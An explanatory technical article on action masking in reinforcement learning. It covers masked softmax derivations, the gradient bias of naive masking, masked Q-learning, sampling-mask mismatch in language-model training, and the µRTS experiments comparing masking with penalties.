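# Action masking: removing invalid or forbidden actions before an agent chooses

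## What does it mean to mask an action?

Action masking is a reinforcement learning technique that removes disallowed actions from an agent's options before it chooses. A program supplies a list with a one or a zero for each action, and every action marked zero gets a probability of zero. Designers of game-playing systems for StarCraft II and Dota 2 relied on the technique in the late 2010s but described it in only a few sentences in their papers. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, wrote what they believed to be the first detailed description of how it works.

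### States, actions and returns

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the *state* of its environment and chooses an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the *reward*. In tic-tac-toe, the state is the board, an action is a square to mark, and the reward might be 1 for a winning move, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise.

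The agent's aim is a high total over time rather than a high reward at the next step. That total is the *return*:

G_t = r_t + γ r_(t+1) + γ² r_(t+2) + …

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. This gives the agent a reason to take the shorter route.

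A *policy*, written π(a|s), gives the probability of choosing action a in state s. The *value function* V(s) is the return the agent can expect on average if it starts in s and follows its policy. Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy.

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. In tic-tac-toe, the transition rule includes the opponent's reply, so the agent's next turn starts from a board with both its own new mark and the opponent's.

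Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, note that the classical theory can allow different actions in different states, though this makes the notation heavier. But a standard neural network has a fixed number of outputs, and graphics processors work fastest when they apply one operation across arrays of a fixed shape. Programmers therefore combine the actions from all states into one list and use it throughout the task. For tic-tac-toe, the list has nine entries, even on the last move, when only one square is open. For Dota 2, it has more than 1.8 million, including purchases that a player without enough gold cannot make. An agent that samples from the full list will often pick an action it cannot take.

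### From scores to a masked choice

A policy network produces one raw score for each action, called a *logit*, which can be any real number. The *softmax* function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results for all actions.

π(a|s) = exp(l_a) / Σ_b exp(l_b)

A higher logit means a higher probability, and the probabilities sum to one. The exponential is never zero, so every action on the list keeps some chance of being selected. Training can therefore make an invalid action rare but not impossible.

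The mask m(s,a) is 1 if the agent may choose action a in state s and 0 if it may not. Multiplying each term by the mask gives the masked policy:

π′(a|s) = m(s,a) exp(l_a) / Σ_b m(s,b) exp(l_b)

An equivalent form is easier to interpret. Let Z, the *valid mass*, be the total probability that the unmasked policy π gives to the allowed actions in state s. Then π′(a|s) = m(s,a) π(a|s) / Z. The mask sets the probability of disallowed actions to zero and scales up the rest by the same factor, 1/Z. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) uses this form for the case where the allowed actions are those that a verifier has found safe.

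In code, programmers usually replace the logits of disallowed actions with a large negative number instead of multiplying by zero, then apply the ordinary softmax. Huang and Ontañón give −100,000,000 as an example. The exponential of such a number is so small that a computer rounds it to zero. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) describes the same method for assigning jobs to machines. Both forms need at least one allowed action in every state. If there is none, the formula that multiplies by zero ends up dividing by zero. Using a large negative number causes a worse failure, because all the logits become equal and the softmax gives every forbidden action the same probability without raising an error.

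Suppose, for example, that it is X's turn in a game of tic-tac-toe. X holds the top-left and top-right corners, and O holds the top-middle square and the centre, so O threatens to complete the middle column. A half-trained network gives the centre a logit of 2, the bottom-middle square 1 and every other square 0.

| Square | Contents | Logit | Unmasked policy π | Mask m | Masked policy π′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
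| Top left | X | 0 | 0.058 | 0 | 0 |
| Top middle | O | 0 | 0.058 | 0 | 0 |
| Top right | X | 0 | 0.058 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle left | open | 0 | 0.058 | 1 | 0.149 |
| Centre | O | 2 | 0.432 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle right | open | 0 | 0.058 | 1 | 0.149 |
| Bottom left | open | 0 | 0.058 | 1 | 0.149 |
| Bottom middle | open | 1 | 0.159 | 1 | 0.405 |
| Bottom right | open | 0 | 0.058 | 1 | 0.149 |

Without the mask, the agent would try an occupied square about 61% of the time, so the valid mass, which is the total probability of the open squares, is 0.39. The mask divides the probability of each open square by 0.39, which keeps their proportions the same. The bottom-middle square is about 2.7 times as likely as any other open square both before and after masking.

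The mask marks all five open squares with a one because the rules permit them, even though only the bottom-middle square blocks O. Choosing any of the other four lets O win on the next move, and the agent has to learn from its rewards that those moves are bad.

### How the learning algorithms use these probabilities

Masking interacts with training because the algorithms that improve a policy work on the same probabilities that the mask changes. Most of the research concerns *policy-gradient* methods. These adjust the network's parameters θ in the direction that raises J, the expected return:

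∇J = E[ Σ_t ∇ log π(a_t|s_t) G_t ]

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction of steepest increase with respect to θ, and E for an average over many episodes played with the current policy. After an episode, the update makes each action taken more likely in proportion to the return that followed it, or less likely if that return was negative.

An example from Huang and Ontañón shows how one such update changes the logits. An agent has four actions with equal logits, so each has a probability of 0.25. It picks one and receives a reward of 1. The gradient is +0.75 for the logit of the chosen action and −0.25 for each of the other three. Those three logits fall even though the agent never tried the actions, because the four probabilities have to sum to one. The next section explains how a mask changes this gradient.

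Raw returns are a noisy signal. When the agent is winning a game comfortably, even a poor move is followed by a high return. Most modern methods replace G_t with the *advantage*, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. Actions with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage become less likely. Subtracting V(s) does not change the gradient on average, as Murphy shows, but it can greatly reduce the variance of the estimate.

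Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a 2017 algorithm used in many masking experiments, discourages large changes to the policy. It collects a batch of play with the current policy, then updates the policy several times on that batch. For each action, it tracks a *probability ratio*: the action's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the batch. If an action's probability goes from 0.10 to 0.13, its ratio is 1.3. PPO gives no further credit for pushing the ratio outside a narrow band around 1, which Huang and Ontañón set at 0.8 to 1.2. If the agent sampled its actions from the masked policy π′, both probabilities in the ratio should be computed with the mask applied.

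*Q-learning* takes another route. It learns Q(s,a) and lets the policy follow from it: choose the action with the highest Q-value, apart from an occasional random action for the sake of exploration. After each step, from state s to state s′ with reward r, it moves its old estimate part of the way towards a better one:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η [ r + γ max_b Q(s′,b) − Q(s,a) ]

The better estimate is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The step size η sets how far the old estimate moves. Unlike the policy-gradient methods above, Q-learning can also learn from data that a different policy collected.

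In Q-learning, the mask acts on the Q-values because there is no softmax to mask. *Novel Multi-Agent Action Masked Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Industrial Assembly Lines* (2025) sets the Q-values of infeasible actions to minus infinity when the agent chooses, and masks them again when the algorithm computes its error. Krasowski and colleagues likewise restrict both the choice and the maximum in the update to allowed actions. The restriction in the update is easy to forget, but it matters because an agent that never takes a masked action never corrects its Q-value for that action. If that value is too high, it would enter the maximum and inflate the estimates of all the states that lead to that action's state.

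### Other ways to handle a disallowed choice

Krasowski and colleagues call masking *preemptive* because it removes actions before the agent chooses. They call a method *post-posed* if it lets the agent choose freely and deals with the choice afterwards, as all the main alternatives to masking do.

The simplest way to handle an invalid choice is to ignore it, so the agent uses up a time step and nothing happens. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) includes this in its list of conventions. An agent that always takes its top-scoring action can then get stuck permanently. In the tic-tac-toe position above, it would pick the centre, see the same board and pick the centre again.

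Penalising an invalid or forbidden action means giving the agent a negative reward for choosing it, so that the agent learns to avoid it. Reboul and colleagues criticise this method, which they describe as the current approach when the mask can't be computed in advance. The penalty can also come with an end to the episode, as in the chess study *VAM* (2026), where a move outside the current mask incurs a fixed penalty and stops play at once. As the penalty grows without limit, the best policy gives such moves zero probability, so a hard mask is the limiting case of a penalty. This equivalence holds for the best policy, which an agent in training has not yet learned.

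Resampling means drawing from the unmasked policy until an allowed action comes up. The resulting actions follow exactly the same distribution as π′. The average number of draws is 1/Z, or about 2.5 in the tic-tac-toe position, and it grows as the valid mass shrinks.

Replacing the choice means running an allowed action instead of the one the agent chose. Krasowski and colleagues found two versions in the literature, one that draws an allowed action at random and one that hands control to a failsafe controller. Random replacement does not give the same probabilities as a mask. In the tic-tac-toe position, it would split the 61% of disallowed probability equally among the five open squares, giving the one good move a probability of 0.28 instead of 0.40. The assembly-line paper defines action masking as blocking an infeasible action and substituting a null action, which this report calls replacement,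 even though the paper's Q-learning version masks before the choice.

Projecting the choice means running the allowed action closest to the one the agent picked. This suits continuous actions such as a steering angle, where "closest" has an obvious meaning. Separate actions may have no sensible measure of distance. For example, if the agent picks the centre square of a board and it is already taken, no open square is a better substitute than another.

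### Reasons to disallow an action

The examples so far all concern actions that the rules forbid, but designers also use masks for other purposes. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) describes masks as excluding actions that are irrelevant, unavailable or unsafe. Zabounidis and colleagues class both unavailable and unsafe actions as invalid, since they count an action as valid only if its preconditions hold and it does not lead to catastrophe, such as walking into lava. Krasowski and colleagues use masks solely for safety.

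An action may be masked because it is invalid, unsafe or forbidden. An *invalid* action is one the agent cannot carry out in the current state, such as marking an occupied square. An *unsafe* action is one the agent can carry out but that leads, immediately or later, to an outcome the designers rule out, such as accelerating towards a stopped car. A *forbidden* action is one the agent can carry out but that a rule or a person does not permit, whether or not it would do any damage. For example, an office assistant program may be able to open a payroll file but not have permission to do so. The categories can overlap, since people often forbid an action because it is unsafe. The mask holds a zero in each case and does not record the reason, so the formula for π′ treats all masked actions alike.

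## Does masking distort the policy gradient?

Masking does not distort the policy gradient as long as the mask depends only on the state and the training code uses the masked probabilities throughout. A policy-gradient update adjusts the logits according to how they affected the probability of the action the agent took. The mask changes that probability after the network produces the logits, so if either condition fails, the update might push the network in the wrong direction. Programmers can use the unmasked probabilities by accident, and some methods for training language models deliberately use masks that depend on something other than the state.

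### Why the gradient stays correct

By the policy gradient theorem, the formula for ∇J given earlier holds for any policy whose probabilities are differentiable in θ. Huang and Ontañón proved that a masked policy's probabilities are differentiable in θ, so the gradient computed from log π′ is the true policy gradient of π′.

A mask seems to threaten differentiability because it works like an if-statement, and functions that switch between two branches often have a jump or a corner at the switch. But here the state alone determines the branch, whatever the value of the logit. In any one state, the mask passes the logit of each allowed action through unchanged, which has a derivative of 1, and replaces the logit of each disallowed action with a constant M, which has a derivative of 0. No change in θ can move an action from one branch to the other. The softmax that follows is also differentiable,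 so π′ is differentiable in θ and the theorem applies:

∇J = E[ Σ_t ∇ log π′(a_t|s_t) G_t ]

The average is over episodes that the agent plays with the masked policy π′, so it is the gradient of the return that π′ earns. It is not the gradient of the return that π would earn without a mask, but training doesn't need that gradient while the mask stays in place.

The four-action example from the previous section shows the difference. All four logits are equal, every action earns a reward of 1, and the episode ends after one step. Suppose now that the third action, a2, is invalid. The masked policy gives each of a0, a1 and a3 a probability of one third. If the agent samples a0, the gradient for the four logits is:

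- without the mask: [0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25]
- with the mask: [0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33]

In the masked gradient, the chosen action's logit gets 1 − π′(a), the logit of every other allowed action b gets −π′(b), and every masked logit gets exactly zero, because masking replaces it with the constant M. Huang and Ontañón point out that masking therefore rescales the probabilities and also excludes masked logits from the update. A masked logit can still change during training, because the network weights that produce it usually serve other actions too and are updated as the network learns about them.

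The set of allowed actions can also vary at random, even in the same state, as when roadworks close a route or an advertiser's budget runs out. Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2019) proved a policy gradient formula for such problems in *Reinforcement Learning When All Actions are Not Always Available*. The agent does not need to know the probability of each set, which may depend on the state but must not depend on θ. They also proved that, under standard conditions on smoothness and step sizes, the gradient tends to zero with probability one, so training settles at a point where no small change improves the policy.

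A correct gradient doesn't guarantee a good policy, because the gradient is also correct when the mask removes the best action. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) describes a paint-shop problem in which an agent stores items in lanes and retrieves them. In one illustrated state, the agent can physically store in two of the lanes or retrieve from two, but a "greedy retrieval" mask allows only the two retrievals. If storing were the better choice in that state, an agent trained with this mask would not learn that, even though its gradient was correct.

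### What naive masking adds to the gradient

In what Huang and Ontañón call *naive invalid action masking*, the agent samples from the masked policy π′, so it never takes an invalid action, but the training code computes the gradient from the unmasked log π. This mistake is easy to make. It doesn't crash the code, and the agent may still learn. Huang and Ontañón tested this version but didn't derive its gradient, so the derivation from here to the end of the discussion of PPO comes from the definitions above, not from their paper.

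For any allowed action, π′(a|s) = π(a|s) / Z(s), where Z is the valid mass. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives:

log π(a|s) = log π′(a|s) + log Z(s)

The naive gradient is therefore the correct gradient plus an extra term:

E[ Σ_t ∇ log π(a_t|s_t) G_t ] = ∇J + E[ Σ_t G_t ∇ log Z(s_t) ]

Z is a softmax sum over the allowed actions divided by a softmax sum over all of them. The derivative of log Z is π′(i) − π(i) for an allowed logit i and −π(i) for a masked one. With four equal logits and a constant return of 1, each allowed logit gets 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, and a2 gets −1/4. Listing the three actions that the agent might sample gives the same answer:

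| Action sampled | Correct gradient, from log π′ | Naive gradient, from log π |
|---|---|---|
| a0 | [2/3, −1/3, 0, −1/3] | [3/4, −1/4, −1/4, −1/4] |
| a1 | [−1/3, 2/3, 0, −1/3] | [−1/4, 3/4, −1/4, −1/4] |
| a3 | [−1/3, −1/3, 0, 2/3] | [−1/4, −1/4, −1/4, 3/4] |
| Average | [0, 0, 0, 0] | [1/12, 1/12, −1/4, 1/12] |

All three actions earn the same reward, so the agent has nothing to learn and the correct average is zero. The naive average is not zero, so the logits keep moving.

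Resampling from π until a valid action comes up gives the same distribution as π′, and it helps to explain where the extra term comes from. A learner that treated every draw as a separate choice would add up the log-probabilities of all the draws, including the rejected ones. In the example, it would reject a2 an average of one third of a time per step. Each rejection would contribute a gradient of [−1/4, −1/4, 3/4, −1/4], and a third of that exactly cancels the naive average. Naive masking treats the final draw as if it came from π but omits the gradients of the rejected draws, which leaves the extra term.

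With positive returns, the extra term lowers the logits of invalid actions, which trains the unmasked policy to avoid them, but it also changes the preferences among allowed actions. It adds π(i)(1/Z − 1), scaled by the return, to the gradient for each allowed action's logit, and this amount is larger for actions that are already more likely. In the tic-tac-toe position from the previous section, a return of 1 would add 0.25 for the bottom-middle square and 0.09 for each other open square, before multiplying by the step size. Bottom-middle is the right move there, but the term would strengthen the policy's preference for a wrong move in the same way if the policy already favoured it.

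Negative returns reverse the extra term, so that it lowers the logits of allowed actions, raises those of invalid ones and flattens the agent's preferences among the allowed actions. Adding a constant to all rewards in a task of fixed length should not change what the agent learns, but it can reverse the extra term by changing the sign of the returns.

### Advantages and the PPO ratio

Using the advantage A(s,a) instead of the raw return removes much of the problem. Because ∇ log Z(s) does not depend on the action, the extra term for state s is ∇ log Z(s) multiplied by the average advantage. If the advantages are exact and computed for π′, their average under π′ is zero by definition, so the extra term is zero in expectation.

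In practice, advantages are estimates. If the value network's estimate is too low by 0.5 in some state, the average advantage there is 0.5, and the extra term returns, multiplied by 0.5. Many PPO programs, including Huang and Ontañón's, also subtract the average advantage of the whole batch. This does not solve the problem, because the average has to be zero in each state, and positive errors in some states can cancel negative errors in others across a batch. Even with exact advantages, the extra term adds noise to each update.

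PPO's probability ratio raises a further problem. With unmasked probabilities, it becomes:

π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s) = [ π′_new(a|s) / π′_old(a|s) ] × [ Z_new(s) / Z_old(s) ]

Suppose the valid mass in the tic-tac-toe position rises from 0.39 to 0.50 during an update, while the masked probability of the bottom-middle square stays the same. The correct ratio is 1, but the naive ratio is 1.28, which is outside the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2. If the move had a positive advantage, PPO would stop reinforcing it even though the agent is no more likely to play it than before.

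After the first update on a batch, the extra term does not cancel even when the advantages are exact, because they still refer to the policy that collected the data and no longer average to zero under the policy being updated. In experiments described in the next section, Huang and Ontañón found that naive masking led to much larger changes between successive policies than correct masking.

### What the training code has to get right

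The code should store each step's mask with the state, action and log-probability, then apply that same mask during the update. By then, the environment has moved on and would return the mask for a later state. If that mask rules out the recorded action, the action's new probability, the PPO ratio and the ratio's gradient are all zero, so the step contributes nothing to training, and no error message appears. The code can recompute a mask from the stored state if the mask is a fixed function of that state, but not if the allowed set is random, as in Chandak and colleagues' problems.

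Some agents choose an action in several parts. In µRTS, a small real-time strategy game that Huang and Ontañón used in their experiments, an action has eight parts, including the unit to command, what it should do and which target it should attack. The network runs a separate softmax for each part and adds the log-probabilities. The code has to apply each part's mask both when sampling and when updating, because omitting it from either step brings back a log Z term for that part.

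Many policy-gradient programs add an *entropy* bonus, a small reward for keeping the policy spread out so that the agent continues to explore. Entropy, written H, is the average of −log π(a|s), and it is highest when all actions are equally likely. The bonus should use the entropy of π′. The entropy of π splits into three parts:

H(π) = h(Z) + Z H(π′) + (1 − Z) H(π among masked actions)

Here h(Z) is the entropy of the split between allowed and masked actions. Only H(π′) concerns choices the agent can make, and its weight is Z. On the largest µRTS map that Huang and Ontañón tested, the agent chooses which unit to command from 576 positions, of which usually two are valid. An untrained network therefore has a valid mass Z of about 0.35% for that part of the action. Almost all of an entropy bonus on π would reward spreading probability over positions the agent cannot select.

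The choice between minus infinity and a large negative number also affects the entropy, which is calculated by multiplying each probability by its logarithm. Both make the masked probability zero, but zero times minus infinity is undefined, whereas zero times −100,000,000 is zero. The undefined product becomes a "not a number" value that can spread through the gradient to every weight in the network. The large negative number must also fit the number format, since −100,000,000 turns into minus infinity in standard 16-bit floating point, where the largest value is 65,504.

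Zabounidis and colleagues used a much milder value, −20, when measuring how far a policy changes if a predicted mask replaces the true one. They used the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which averages the log of the ratio between two sets of probabilities. It becomes infinite if one mask allows an action that the other rules out completely. A logit of −20 keeps it finite because the exponential of −20 is about two billionths rather than zero. That works for weighting a loss, but it would be a poor way to enforce a prohibition, because masked actions would regain a noticeable probability if training pushed all the allowed logits down towards −20 as well.

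A state in which every action is masked needs separate treatment. The large-negative-number method replaces every logit in that state with the same constant, which makes all the forbidden actions equally likely and every gradient zero. The policy update therefore cannot change how the agent behaves there. Boutilier, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *Planning and Learning with Stochastic Action Sets*, avoid this by assuming that some default action, such as doing nothing, is always available. They note that ending the process when no action is available would also be consistent. The code should raise an error if an empty mask turns up anywhere else.

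### Masked values and Q-learning

The value network in a policy-gradient method, often called the *critic*, needs no change if it learns V(s) from observed returns. Those returns come from the masked policy π′, so the critic learns that policy's value. If the critic learns Q-values instead, the code has to average them using the probabilities of π′ to obtain V(s). Otherwise, the average will include estimates for actions the agent never tries.

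Q-learning has no policy gradient, but the maximum in its update has to leave out masked actions. Boutilier and colleagues showed that Q-learning with this restriction is sound even when the set of allowed actions varies at random. They relied on the fact that an available action's Q-value does not depend on which other actions are available at that moment. The best policy can therefore rank all the actions in each state and take the highest-ranked one available.

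They also give an example of what happens when the calculation ignores availability. In state 1, the agent can stay or go to state 2, and either choice earns 0.5. In state 2, two actions lead back to state 1. "Down" is always available and earns nothing, while "Up" earns 1 but is available only with probability p. If the calculation assumes "Up" is always available, the agent goes to state 2 every time. When p is 0.2, it earns an average of 0.7 over each two-step round trip, compared with 1 for staying in state 1 for two steps. Masking only at the moment of choice does not fix this, because the values that led the agent to state 2 are wrong.

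The soundness result does not extend to Q-values approximated by a function with shared parameters. Chandak and colleagues built a two-state example in which all rewards, and therefore all true values, are zero. It has one parameter for "left", starting at −2, and one for "right", starting at −5. The agent repeatedly replays a single transition, which ends in a state where only "right" is available. If the update takes its maximum over available actions only, the second parameter falls without limit. If it takes the maximum over all actions, that parameter settles at −4, which is wrong but stable. Ordinary Q-learning is already known to diverge in examples of this kind, so restricting the maximum corrects the target but does not remove the instability.

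Keane, Keyser and Kedziora (2025) prove in *Strategy Masking* that "masked Q-learning" converges, but their mask is a list of weights on the components of the reward. They trained agents to play Coup, a card game of bluffing, with separate rewards for winning, lying, challenging a lie and baiting an opponent into a false challenge. A weight of zero on the reward for lying makes the agent ignore that reward, but the agent can still choose to lie. Zabounidis and colleagues cite the theorem as an analysis of masking in value-based reinforcement learning. With fixed weights, though, masked Q-learning is ordinary Q-learning on the weighted sum of the rewards, so the theorem provides no evidence about removing actions.

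### When the policy sets its own mask

In reinforcement learning for language models, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next *token*, a word or part of a word. Programs that generate text often exclude unlikely tokens. *Top-k* sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. *Top-p* or *nucleus* sampling keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p. *Min-p* sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the highest one. All three then rescale the kept probabilities to sum to one. The result is a masked policy π′, and its valid mass Z is the total probability of the kept tokens before rescaling.

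The logits determine these masks, so the proof for state-dependent masks no longer applies. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.31 and 0.09, and p is 0.9. The first two add up to 0.91, so the third is masked. If a small update changes the probabilities to 0.60, 0.29 and 0.11, the first two add up to only 0.89, so the third is no longer masked. Its probability after masking jumps from zero to 0.11, and the policy has no gradient at that jump.

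A more common difficulty arises when a fast inference engine generates the text and a separate training program computes the gradient. If the engine truncates the vocabulary and the trainer uses the full softmax, the result is naive masking. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026) analyse this case for models that learn from automatically checked answers, in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*. Adding a constant to every advantage moves the logits in proportion to π′ − π, as in the four-action example. They prove that, under top-k, top-p or min-p sampling, a positive constant concentrates the policy and a negative constant spreads it out.

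Top-p and top-k sampling keep very unlikely tokens from becoming training targets, but they leave the old policy and the current policy with different sets of possible actions, which makes the probability ratio invalid. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), a report on the language model of that name, describes a remedy called "Keep Sampling Mask". DeepSeek-AI saves the truncation mask when the old policy generates text and applies the same mask to the current policy during training. It reports that combining this with top-p sampling keeps the model's language consistent during training, but gives no figures for this.

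Saving the mask also restores the proof's conditions during an update, because the saved set does not change with θ. The gradient is then correct for a policy limited to the saved sets, although the next round of generation will use new ones. The same report uses the term "Off-Policy Sequence Masking" for a different operation, which leaves whole responses out of the training loss if they had a negative advantage and the policy has since moved too far from the one that produced them. That operation does not restrict which tokens the model can choose.

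Wang and colleagues list Microsoft AI, Xiaomi and Cognition among the other developers that reapply the sampling mask. *Stale but Stable* (2026), a paper on training with slightly outdated data, gives the same method as a formula, but its own experiments simply turn truncation off, so the engine and the trainer both use the full vocabulary. This removes the mismatch but allows very unlikely tokens back into the training data.

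Multiplying each token's gradient by the probability ratio π/π′ does not correct the problem. The ratio equals Z for every token the sampler can produce, so it shrinks the correct gradient and the extra term alike. Wang and colleagues found that token-level ratios left 98% of the drift in place on a model with 2 billion parameters. The mismatch can also be hard to spot. They note that the inference engine vLLM by default returns log-probabilities from before truncation, which makes the calculated ratio 1.

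Their experiments also show why it isn't enough for advantages to average to zero overall. In the training method they studied, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, so the advantages sum to zero across the group. But the training loss is computed per token, and long answers fail more often, so negative advantages get more weight. Under truncated sampling, this pushed entropy up. Rebalancing the advantages to remove the net effect only delayed the rise in runs of 100 steps. The failed answers tended to pass through states where the model was less certain, so the errors cancelled on average but not within each state. Four PPO updates per batch instead of one made the drift seven times as large, which fits the argument above that the extra term stops cancelling after the first update.

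Wang and colleagues then compared the remedies on a 9-billion-parameter model solving mathematics problems. After ten training steps, applying the sampling mask in the trainer gave an accuracy 8.8 percentage points higher than leaving the mismatch in place. With no truncation, the two versions did equally well, which is good evidence that the mismatch caused the difference. However, the model had already trained for 20 steps with the mismatch, so part of the gain may have come from repairing earlier damage, and a run that applies the mask from the start might gain less.

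In *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) mask very unlikely tokens to make training more stable, accepting a small bias in the training objective. An inference engine and a trainer round numbers differently, so they produce slightly different probabilities even with identical weights. The possible error in the log-probability is largest for unlikely tokens, so the method masks every token less than about 2.3 millionths as likely as the most likely one, in both programs. Each program computes its own mask, so the masks can differ for a token near the threshold. If the engine samples a token that the trainer has masked, the ratio of the trainer's probability to the engine's becomes zero, and the answer containing that token drops out of the gradient.

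*Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) had already introduced a method that keeps the mask fixed for a set number of steps at a time. The method, Natural Language Policy Optimization, takes its top-p mask from a copy of the policy and refreshes the copy only after those steps. Between refreshes, the mask does not depend on the parameters being trained, so the original proof applies.

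Reapplying the sampling mask is unsuitable for some kinds of training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a student model that learns to match a teacher model's probabilities. The student generates text with top-p sampling at 0.99, but the training loss compares the two models over the whole vocabulary at each step. The Beam developers chose not to mask this comparison because masking would change the probabilities the student is meant to match. Masking the teacher to its own nucleus could also make the loss infinite wherever the student gave some probability to a token outside that nucleus. The log Z error of naive masking does not arise, because the loss at each step sums over all tokens and so does not depend on which one the student sampled.

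## Why does masking train better than penalising invalid actions?

Masking trains better mainly because a masked agent spends none of its steps on invalid actions, while a penalised agent has to learn which actions are invalid before it can learn much else. A penalised agent that learns to avoid an action in one state can also end up avoiding it in states where it is valid and necessary. Masking has a large advantage when only a few of many actions are valid, but a well-chosen penalty can do about as well when a large share are valid.

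### The µRTS harvesting experiment

Huang and Ontañón compared the two methods in µRTS, the small strategy game from the previous section. The agent controls a base and a worker in one corner of a square map and must harvest resources as fast as it can. It gets a reward of 1 each time the worker picks up a resource and another 1 each time the worker delivers one to the base, so a return of 40 means 20 complete trips. A game lasts at most 200 steps, and the opponent's units never move.

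The agent selects a unit by its position, and usually only the positions of the base and the worker are valid. A randomly chosen position is therefore valid 12.5% of the time on a 4×4 map but only 0.35% of the time on a 24×24 map. Huang and Ontañón trained agents with PPO on four map sizes to test how well each strategy worked as the number of invalid actions grew. They trained each agent for 500,000 steps and repeated every run with four random seeds.

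The experiment compared four strategies. Some agents received a penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 for each invalid action. Others had a mask that removed invalid units and attack targets. A third group used naive masking, which samples actions with the mask but computes the gradient without it. The fourth strategy was to train agents with the correct mask and then test them without it. The table gives the average return over the last ten games.

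| Strategy | 4×4 | 10×10 | 16×16 | 24×24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 0 | 30.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Penalty of 0.01 | 40.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Penalty of 0.1 | 30.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Penalty of 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Masking | 40.00 | 40.00 | 40.00 | 40.00 |
| Naive masking | 59.61 | 40.00 | 40.00 | 38.50 |
| Mask removed after training | 33.53 | 25.93 | 17.32 | 17.37 |

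The masked agents reached a return of 40 on every map, after 8.7% of the training steps on the smallest map and 18.4% on the largest. The paper's text gives roughly 12% for all maps, which is the average of the four figures and doesn't show the increase. Still, the training time needed only about doubled while the number of positions grew 36-fold.

On the 4×4 map, a penalty of 0.01 eventually worked as well as masking, but the agents took 14.3% of training to reach a return of 40. On the three larger maps, none of the penalties produced an average return above 1.

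### What the penalised agents learned

The penalties taught the agents to avoid invalid units. On the 24×24 map, agents with no penalty selected an empty position in about 198 of the 200 steps, while those with a penalty of 0.01 or 0.1 eventually stopped doing so entirely. These agents selected their own idle units but still failed to harvest. A penalty of 1 was less reliable on this map. Agents trained with it averaged 50 empty selections per game, as would happen if one run in four never learned to avoid them.

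Huang and Ontañón write that penalised agents sometimes struggled to find even the first reward. As an example, they say that agents with a penalty of 0.01 took 3.43% of training to find one on the 10×10 map, but their table gives 1.57% for that penalty and 3.43% for a penalty of 1. Masked agents needed at most 0.08%, or about 400 steps. On average, every group of penalised agents found a reward within the first 4% of training, and their main failure was not learning from it afterwards.

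The size of the penalties may explain part of this failure. An untrained agent on the 24×24 map selects an invalid unit about 199 times per game. At 1 per invalid selection, the penalties total about 199, while a complete harvesting trip earns 2. The agent can improve fastest by avoiding penalties, and it can do that by always selecting the base, which never moves and cannot harvest. This is only a possible explanation, because the measures in the experiment don't distinguish the base from the worker. *Learning to Recharge* (2023) found similar behaviour in simulated drones that had to cover an area and recharge, where some agents without a mask never took off.

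A penalty also adds noise to the update. The µRTS agent samples the eight parts of an action separately, but all eight share one advantage. If the agent selects an empty position and the command "harvest", the penalty lowers the probability of "harvest" too, even though the position was the only mistake. The noise averages out over many samples, but the agent may need a lot of them when almost every sample is invalid.

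Removing the penalty does not make an unmasked agent train as well as a masked one. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* argues that penalties shift the agent's effort from making good decisions to learning which actions are invalid, so it gave its unmasked agent no penalty and replaced each invalid choice with a random valid one. With 15 jobs and 15 machines, the unmasked agent's reward was less stable over 5 million training steps and ended lower than the masked agent's. Some of that gap may come from the random replacements, which make the unmasked agent's results depend on actions it did not choose.

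### Naive masking and removing the mask

Naive masking produced good final returns. On the 4×4 map, the agents learned to cross to the other side and harvest more resources there, which raised their return to 59.6. In Huang and Ontañón's table, naive masking has a higher return than correct masking on one map, an equal return on two and a lower one on the largest, although they write that its return was the best on almost all maps.

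Naive masking trained more slowly and less stably. It took 11.7% of training to reach 40 on the smallest map, 30.6% on the 16×16 map and 49.1% on the largest. Correct masking took 18.4% on the largest map. Naive masking also produced a much higher KL divergence between successive policies than any other strategy. The extra gradient term described in the previous section would have this effect. Huang and Ontañón warn that such large policy changes could hurt performance on harder tasks.

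Agents trained with a mask kept some of their ability when it was removed. On the 24×24 map, they selected an empty position in about 150 of 200 steps but still earned a reward of 17.4. They chose a valid unit about a quarter of the time, compared with 0.35% for an untrained network. Huang and Ontañón conclude that these agents did significantly better than agents trained with penalties. This is true on the three larger maps, but on the 4×4 map, agents trained with a penalty of 0.01 earned a reward of 40, compared with 33.5 for agents whose mask was removed.

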